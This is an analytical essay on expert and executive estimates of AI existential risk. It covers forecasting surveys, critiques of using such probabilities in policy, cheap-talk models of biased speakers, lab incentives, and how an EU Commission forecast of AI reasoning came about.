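The most thorough attempt to get people's estimates to converge was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters explained their forecasts to one another over four months and could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

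The institute then studied a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

That fits other research on why experts differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. Experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, and those who saw it as an agent tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace disputes about AI's future to assumptions about history and technological change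 that no technical result can settle. They note that Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists gave separate answers for a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. For comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports forecasts from Metaculus users, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports forecasts from people who attended a discussion at Harvard.

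| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 10% |
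| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | Mean about 3% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |

Amodei's 10 to 25% and Musk's 10 to 20% are high but not unusual. Between 41 and 51% of the AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. The leaders were also mostly estimating the chance of broader outcomes than extinction, which should make their numbers higher. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is further from the specialists' median than Amodei's is, and well below even the superforecasters'.

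Agreement would be better evidence if the groups were representative and had reached their views independently. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, though Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance, and found no sign of a large bias. 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. People who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers, either because studying the subject made them more worried or because they were already worried when they began. Selection can shift an average a long way, as it did with the Harvard audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the topic.

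### Do they move when the evidence does?

The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023. That stability may reflect settled judgment or just habit. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved up their estimate of when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 13 years, yet the mean probability they gave extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. That is odd if faster progress is more dangerous, as the 2026 panel clearly believes.

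The panel's own figures also show no sign that four years of remarkable AI progress made specialists more pessimistic. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. The 2026 panel put it at 10%, even assuming rapid progress. Different people answered each time, so the comparison is loose.

Amodei's range has hardly moved since 2023 either. That is easier to defend in his case, because he expected AI to improve very quickly, so its progress has given him little reason to change his mind. Someone who thought today's AI was decades away should probably have revised their views.

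### What can nearer events tell us?

People who have a view about catastrophe usually also have views about the next few years, and those can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's forecasts with results on four AI benchmarks, including the Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists, who were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But across all 38 questions with known answers, individuals' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw.

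Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasters who were much more worried than most. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. The researchers surveyed in 2023, by contrast, thought AI was 27 years away from solving long-standing mathematical problems such as those on the Millennium Prize list. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about three years later, in November 2026.

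These results support only part of the case for a high p(doom), which requires both that AI soon becomes extremely powerful and that people then fail to control it or use it safely. Benchmark scores are evidence about AI's power, and a forecaster who predicts every score correctly can still be wrong about whether people will control it.

Some forecasts of harm can be checked. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. But a software error that brought down a power grid would count, and it would be weak evidence of whether AI might one day take control from people. Repeated failures to contain or shut down powerful systems would be more relevant, as would years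 of doing both successfully.

### The case against using the numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore these probabilities. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A probability can't provide that justification without the reasoning behind it. Few people would prepare for an alien landing just because two academics put the probability at 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor then examine three possible sources of such reasoning.

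Inductive estimates rely on past cases, and there are none for superintelligence. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

Deductive estimates rely on a trusted model. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilization-ending asteroid impact, though none has happened in recorded history, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Researchers have tried to model when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and these models also leave out loss of control.

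That leaves subjective estimates, which depend on the forecaster's judgment. Even among the tournament's AI specialists, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to believe about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of everything, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Using the Brier score, we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which was better.

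That figure overstates the difficulty because it assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and fewer than 100,000 questions would be enough, though that is still far more than any tournament asks. But a habit of never going below 25% would show up within a few hundred questions, so rarity is a lesser obstacle to checking an estimate like Amodei's. The main obstacle is that skill at forecasting elections or benchmarks may not carry over to an event unlike any other, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue.

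They suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They accept that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

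### How far do the replies go?

One reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI is unnecessary or, as they also claim, that it would probably increase the danger. Their burden of proof is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify limiting people's freedom, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

A related reply is that every decision implies an estimate, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety measure costs C and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction r. If the catastrophe has probability p and would do damage L, the measure is worth its cost when

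p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output, then a $100 billion measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if it refuses to name a number.

This also suggests finding the decision threshold before arguing about p(doom). A doctoral student who studies AI risk recommends this order in a comment on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, because the number matters only where it could change a decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

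At a threshold of 1%, the median estimate of the tournament's AI specialists would justify the measure and that of its superforecasters would not, so the available numbers can't settle whether to adopt it. If the same protection cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%, and both medians would be above it. At $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and both would be below it. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that governments shouldn't base very expensive policies on these estimates alone. But governments that refuse to estimate still have to choose, as the replies correctly point out, and even a rough range can be enough to decide on cheap precautions.

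The calculation no longer works if L has no limit. Some philosophers count all the people who would never be born after an extinction, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability, whether 1% or 25%, justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes belief in God rational.

### What does "10%" mean?

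Someone who says 10% may have worked through the possible routes to catastrophe, estimated the probability of each and checked the total. Others have an impression of serious danger and choose a round number to match it. For some speakers, 10% means little more than "I can't rule this out", and they might have said 5% or 20% on another day.

The number may also depend on an assumption about how people respond. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building products. One speaker may give 10% as a forecast of what will happen and another as a warning of what will happen if nobody acts, so only the first speaker's number should fall when governments respond.

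Listeners cannot hear these differences. People know percentages from weather reports and medical leaflets, where 10% usually summarizes many past cases, so they may mistake a guess for a measurement. Others hear only a category. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for probabilities about a thousand times lower. Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade, which could mean 10% or one in a billion.

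How people should respond to a 10% chance depends on what is at stake. It is low enough to leave the umbrella at home when the risk is rain, but high enough to ground a plane when the risk is a crash. A listener who takes 10% to mean "probably not" has understood the number correctly but may miss that the speaker meant it as a warning.

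## What do leaders gain or lose by the numbers they give?

When a chief executive says on a podcast that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, investors, job applicants and legislators use that number for different decisions. The table shows how such an estimate could plausibly affect each audience. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are.

| Audience | High chance of catastrophe | Low chance, or no number |
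|---|---|---|
| Investors | Suggests a powerful product, but also lawsuits, delays and strict rules | Suggests fewer obstacles, and perhaps a more ordinary product |
| Recruits | Attracts people who want to work on safety, who may quit if the company seems careless | Attracts people who want to build quickly |
| Customers | Makes the product sound capable, and possibly unsafe to rely on | Reassures cautious buyers |
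| Legislators | Strengthens the case for rules, including rules that bind the speaker | Strengthens the case for leaving the industry alone |
| Rivals | May help with a joint slowdown, or look like an attempt to hold them back | Suggests that the speaker will keep racing |
| The public | Brings attention and fear, and may seem candid or reckless | May seem calm or evasive |

Predicting an early date for AGI nearly always helps a company with investors if it is spending heavily now and hoping for revenue later. Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, describes the labs' race to the stock market as "also a race to sell a story". He cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing, and will fall $800 billion short. An investor who expects AGI in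 2028 will find that revenue much easier to believe in than one who expects it in 2045.

Recruits were especially important to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the community of people worried about AI safety. Many would have had little reason to join a company whose chief executive put the risk at 0.01%. But employees who join because of a warning can later demand that the company act on it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly over safety in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

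A lab leader who warns of disaster sounds closer to the public than to much of the industry. The Decoder reports a survey in which 64% of Americans worried about losing jobs to AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was a "night and day" gap between a wary public and much more optimistic AI experts.

### When declaring AGI was worth money

For several years, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care when AGI arrived. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, but its rights to the technology lasted only until AGI arrived, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. According to Fortune (2025), observers saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. In February 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed self-declared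 AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking".

The definition of AGI was also negotiable. In public, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. But documents it gave investors used a different test, according to a report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his history of the clause. By that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion.

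OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the AGI clause in their agreement in October 2025 and dropped it six months later. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% and kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reached AGI, but some of its exclusive rights would still end with AGI. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 removed the panel and the AGI trigger.

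Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Altman made all of his best-known AGI forecasts while the clause was in force. Although a forecast could not trigger the clause, it could remind Microsoft that OpenAI might do so. Altman no longer has that reason to favor an early date, but he still needs to impress investors.

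### What a listener can learn from a biased speaker

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker and nobody can verify it at the time. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth.

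Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the number and wants the listener to believe it is 0.1 higher. The listener wants to be right. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance from their target, as in the version of this model that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches.

Suppose a speaker wants the listener to believe a probability 0.1 higher than the true one. If the listener took exact numbers at face value, the speaker would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would add another 0.1 to compensate, and soon the listener could learn nothing from the numbers.

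Broad categories can still work, because they don't let the speaker exaggerate by just a little. Suppose the speaker says only "low" or "high", and the dividing line is x. A listener who hears "low" should guess the midpoint of the lower range, x/2. A listener who hears "high" should guess the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. When the truth is exactly x, the speaker must find the two guesses equally good, or speakers near the line would switch to the other word. The speaker's target, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the guesses:

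x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

The solution is x = 0.3. The speaker says "low" when the truth is below 0.3, and the listener guesses 0.15. The speaker says "high" when the truth is above 0.3, and the listener guesses 0.65. Neither has a reason to change. For example, a speaker who knows the truth is 0.2 wants the listener to believe 0.3. The guess of 0.15 misses that target by 0.15, and the guess of 0.65 would miss it by 0.35, so the speaker is better off saying "low".

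With a bias of 0.1, at most two categories are possible. With a bias of 0.05, there could be three, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. When there are two categories, the dividing line is at 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or higher, the speaker would always say "high" and the listener would learn nothing.

Even a biased speaker can be useful, though. A listener who heard nothing and always guessed 0.5 would have an average squared error of 0.083, and hearing one of the speaker's two words cuts that to 0.031. But "high" covers 0.3 to 1, and the listener can't narrow it down. If lab leaders' statements work similarly, a p(doom) of 10% and one of 25% may both just mean "serious".

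### Where lab leaders fit the model

Lab leaders resemble the speaker in the model in some ways. They have seen AI systems that outsiders haven't, they benefit from what people believe about AI, and nobody can check a catastrophe probability when they give it. But unlike the speaker, no lab leader knows the true probability. Access to an unreleased system helps them judge how capable AI will be next year, but it helps much less in judging whether governments will cope.

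The listener in the model also knows which way the speaker is biased and by how much. People disagree even about which way lab leaders are biased. Some critics think Amodei exaggerates the danger to sell Claude, and others think he plays it down for the same reason.

Having several audiences can make a speaker more honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons showed that a speaker may be credible in public even if neither audience could trust them in private, because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. An executive might like to tell legislators that AI is dangerous and customers that it is safe, but both groups read the same interviews.

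Lying itself can also harm the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and statements that listeners can verify. In its model, speakers still exaggerate, but listeners can learn more as the penalty for lying grows. Dated forecasts fall between these extremes because a public failure can damage the forecaster's reputation. So do statements to investors once a company sells shares, because misleading investors can bring legal liability.

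Leaders can also back their words with a costly signal, an act whose net cost is higher for someone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses. Suppose delaying a model would cost a company $1 billion. An executive who believes the delay would prevent serious harm might think that worth $2 billion, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary would see no benefit. Only the first would choose the delay, so outsiders can learn something about the executive's beliefs from that choice. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies the extreme case, in which a speaker can deliberately destroy money. Economists had already shown that having this option can let a speaker communicate more than words alone would.

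Signing an open letter is a much weaker signal. In March 2023, Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that same month he incorporated the company that became xAI. The company had no powerful model to pause, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

### What other forecasters and executives do

Professional economic forecasters face similar temptations. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two theories of how they respond. In the first, forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the most accurate. Those who agree with everyone else would have to share it, so forecasters exaggerate how their views differ from the consensus. In the second, forecasters want to appear well informed. If their audience assumes they are honest, they move their forecasts toward the consensus. Once the audience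 allows for this, the forecasts are no longer biased, but they are less precise.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's paper is theoretical, but Laster, Bennett and Geoum had tested a related idea in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They grouped professional forecasts of US economic growth by the forecaster's type of employer. Independent forecasting firms, which had the most to gain from publicity, gave the forecasts furthest from the consensus.

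The contest theory seems to better explain lab leaders' forecasts of when AGI will arrive. An executive who correctly names the year will be famous for it, while bold forecasts that missed have so far done little damage to the leaders who made them. Interviewers still ask Musk for dates, for example. But Altman's "few thousand days" looks more like a vague forecast meant to protect his reputation.

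Executives also have an incentive to promote their company when it is about to sell shares. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) compared listed companies that were issuing new shares with similar companies that weren't. About six months before the offering, the issuers began to publish much more information about themselves, especially in the kinds of disclosure they controlled most. Those that increased their disclosure most sharply later lost more of their market value, which suggested to Lang and Lundholm that some had been hyping their shares.

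But the companies did not make more forward-looking statements before their offerings, probably because securities law discourages such statements. The study is therefore a good reason to be careful with flattering figures that AI companies publish before a share sale, but a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts.

### Sincere belief

The simplest explanation for a warning is that the speaker believes it. Anthropic gives this account of itself, and its founding partly supports it. Former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, although some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. If the belief is sincere, we would expect the warnings to predate the companies, to stay much the same whether or not the company is raising money, and to sometimes lead the speaker to give something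 up.

Several of the warnings predate the companies. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote about the need to prepare for superintelligence to avert disaster. Musk said in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Altman said something similar about superintelligence in February 2015. They co-founded OpenAI that December. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) while at Google, five years before Anthropic existed, but the paper was about accidents in machine learning and did not predict catastrophe. None of them was promoting a product of the companies they later founded, though they may since have acquired other reasons to repeat the warnings.

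Amodei's estimate has barely changed as Anthropic has raised money at higher valuations. He first gave it less than two weeks after Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company. He gave another in September 2025, the month Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $183 billion. By June 2026, when he repeated the original range, the valuation was $965 billion and the company had filed confidentially to go public. This is evidence against the idea that he adjusts the number to suit investors. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had gone a long period without needing money, because his estimates from that period could be compared with these.

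The evidence on what leaders have given up is mixed. Anthropic's founders took a real risk when they left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, though leaving has since made them extremely rich. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive but leaves them with influence and status. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, credits it with some good decisions made "at substantial cost".

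Anthropic has also kept building more powerful models. Its leaders could do this and still mean what they say, though many critics take it as proof that they can't. Someone who thinks that others will build dangerous AI anyway might want a more careful company to get there first. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong writer infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use its lead for safety research. The writer considers this plan deeply flawed, but a person who sincerely feared catastrophe could still follow it.

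### Marketing

A second explanation is that warnings advertise the product, since a system that could end civilization must be very powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves argues more broadly that talk of existential risk lets investors present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. If this is right, warnings should cluster around product launches and fundraising and come mainly from people with something to sell.

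AI companies' warnings sometimes coincide with their product releases and fundraising. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, June 2026) pointed out that within two weeks both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI progress, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidentially to sell shares. But these companies release models and raise money so often that a warning in almost any month would fall close to one or the other.

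The prediction about who gives warnings fits the evidence much less well. Hinton and Bengio both gave warnings, although Hinton had already left Google and Bengio has never run a company like these. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 shared their worry. Meta promoted its AI for years while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, ridiculed such fears.

Marketing is a more convincing explanation for forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. Amodei made his 90% forecast about code a few weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Code. He may well have believed it, but a company selling a coding tool would also want customers to hear it.

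### Rules that burden rivals

A third explanation is that large companies want to frighten governments into passing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of this in 2023. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. If this is right, we would expect companies that issue warnings to support rules with high fixed costs for everyone and resist rules that mainly bind themselves.

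Anthropic wants regulation. In its public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) lists among its goals that safety should be "a universal practice backstopped by law". But someone who sincerely fears AI would want that too, so the details of the rules a company favors are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general.

Those details support different conclusions. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied to Anthropic but not to most startups. Anthropic opposed the original version and gave the amended one qualified support. Neither account quite fits this, since a company seeking to burden small rivals would have had no use for the bill, and one that sincerely feared catastrophe might have backed it sooner. More recently, a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so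 much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing. A single national law would be convenient for Anthropic, but also for its competitors, and small companies have even more trouble complying with many different state laws.

Altman's record fits self-interest better, but it doesn't fit a steady campaign to burden rivals either. In 2023 he proposed to the US Senate that the government license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

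### Understatement for commercial reasons

Some of the people most worried about AI think that lab leaders understate the danger. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's January 2026 essay uses the term "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover" and makes those who are more worried sound unreasonable. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sees the essay as part of an industry strategy. Stewart thinks companies demand definitive proof of danger before they change course, when they should have to show that their own work is safe.

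If commercial pressure leads executives to understate the risk, we would expect them to give lower numbers than their employees do, or to avoid numbers altogether. Altman, Hassabis and Pichai have all avoided giving numbers, and Altman's language has become milder since 2015. Amodei is the main exception, since he gives higher numbers than his co-founder Benjamin Mann or the median researcher. If he is understating the risk, his private estimate would be even higher. Comparing executives with their own staff would be a better test, but no company has published a survey of its employees' estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

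Mowshowitz also expects powerful AI later than Amodei does, giving it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If Mowshowitz is right about both timing and danger, Amodei makes AI sound closer and less dangerous than it is, and both errors would please investors. But someone who is optimistic about safety and has spent years watching AI improve quickly could make the same errors honestly.

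Sincere belief explains the early warnings and Amodei's steady numbers better than the other explanations. Commercial interest helps explain why some leaders avoid percentages and why the product forecasts are so bold. One person can easily have both motives, and the balance probably differs between Amodei, Altman and Musk.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what the company's staff and US adults expect from AI. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of these staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

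A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes how the two surveys worked. Anthropic polled its own staff from August 9 to 12, and 1,334 people from all departments answered. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults later that month and weighted the results to match the population. Between 12 and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The differences in method are too small to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

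If Anthropic's leaders were inventing early arrival dates to impress investors, employees who work with its unreleased models would probably notice, and many would give more cautious answers in an internal poll. The poll result is therefore decent evidence that the company's public optimism about AI's abilities is sincere. Staff may still disagree with the company's dates, since someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 may think early 2027 is far too soon for "powerful AI". The poll covered abilities, work and jobs, so it doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe.

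Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result. It published on October 16, and its *Announcements* say that it began presenting its shares to investors on November 10. Staff had answered in August, but Anthropic had already filed confidentially to go public by then, and many of them presumably owned shares.

### Why sincere people can still be wrong

Employees can all be sincere and still be a biased sample. People who think AI is overhyped rarely apply to Anthropic, and those who change their minds after joining can leave. The 1,334 who answered were also at most about a quarter of the more than 5,000 employees the company had by November, and the most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to respond. Selection by belief is even stronger among founders, since someone who thought in 2021 that powerful AI was 50 years away would have had little reason to start Anthropic.

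Working at a lab also changes what people see. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. The staff may be seeing effects that will later reach other workplaces. They may also be generalizing from software, where AI works unusually well, to jobs where it doesn't.

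People can misjudge even their own experience. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and they estimated that AI had doubled it by March 2026. METR suspects that the highest estimates were too high. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people in earlier research had overestimated how much AI helped them.

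Money can influence beliefs without anyone lying. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a legal case and asked them to predict what a judge would award. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Pairs who learned their roles before reading the file made predictions much further apart than pairs who learned them afterward, even though accuracy could earn them a bonus. Those who knew their side first had apparently interpreted the evidence in its favor.

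Lab leaders read nearly all the evidence about AI after choosing a side, and with a great deal at stake. Their shares give them a reason to believe that AI will soon be enormously valuable. They also have a reason to believe that the danger is manageable, at least by a company like theirs, because otherwise they would have to consider stopping. An executive who came to hold both beliefs for these reasons would still be sincere in stating them.

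## How did the numbers enter government before 2026?

Governments act for many reasons at once, so people can easily credit an executive's remark with a policy that would have come anyway. The strongest evidence of influence is a document, such as a memo or a reply to an information request, in which officials name the statement as a basis for what they did. A public citation is weaker evidence. A minister who quotes a lab leader knows about the warning and finds it useful, but may have chosen the policy for other reasons and looked for a quotation afterward. Timing alone shows very little, because lab leaders talk about AI's future so often that nearly any AI policy will follow one of their statements within weeks.

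A document showing that officials relied on a statement may not prove that the statement changed policy. They may have used it to write a speech that no money or rule depended on. Anyone who claims that it changed policy also has to argue that the policy would have been different without it.

### Human reasoning "next year"

The best documented case comes from the European Union. On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, told a conference on the EU's next long-term budget that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

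Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of the current one from the start, on plans drawn up in 2019 and 2020, and its tools for responding to surprises were worth less than 4%. AI was one example of a change that planners had missed, and she moved straight on to storms, floods and heatwaves. Her argument would hold even if the new forecast was wrong, because expectations had still moved by decades within one budget period.

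Von der Leyen's wording had become more confident over 18 months. In November 2023, in her *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), she said that she did not know how close machines were to reasoning, and that some people expected it in five years while others did not. In February 2025, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) in Paris, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." Three months later, she said "we expect" instead of "some expect".

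### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its own departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Amodei, Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. It also supplied quotations, as Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*.

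Outsiders rarely get evidence this direct, but officials wrote the reply months after the speech and may have listed whatever sources they could find to support the sentence, instead of what the speechwriter had read. The ICCL found that a link in the Commission's reply pointed to an address associated with ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. If someone at the Commission asked a chatbot for sources after the request came in, the list is weak evidence of where the forecast came from. The Paris speech still shows that the idea was circulating in von der Leyen's office by February.

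On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the letter's main paragraphs, which call von der Leyen's claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe what the executives had said as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories asked her to retract the claim, scrutinize similar ones and seek impartial scientific evidence. More than 200 people had signed within a week.

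The signatories named the three executives as the Commission's sources but left out Bengio, which made their case look stronger than it was. Bengio has no AI company to promote, and the Commission could reasonably have replied that its sources included one of the world's best-known computer scientists.

A Commission spokesperson said that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and added, "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The wording of the speech partly supports this, since a machine can approach human reasoning without reaching it. But the spokesperson's statement was milder than the speech, in which von der Leyen said she expected something to happen in a particular year. Most people would call that a prediction.

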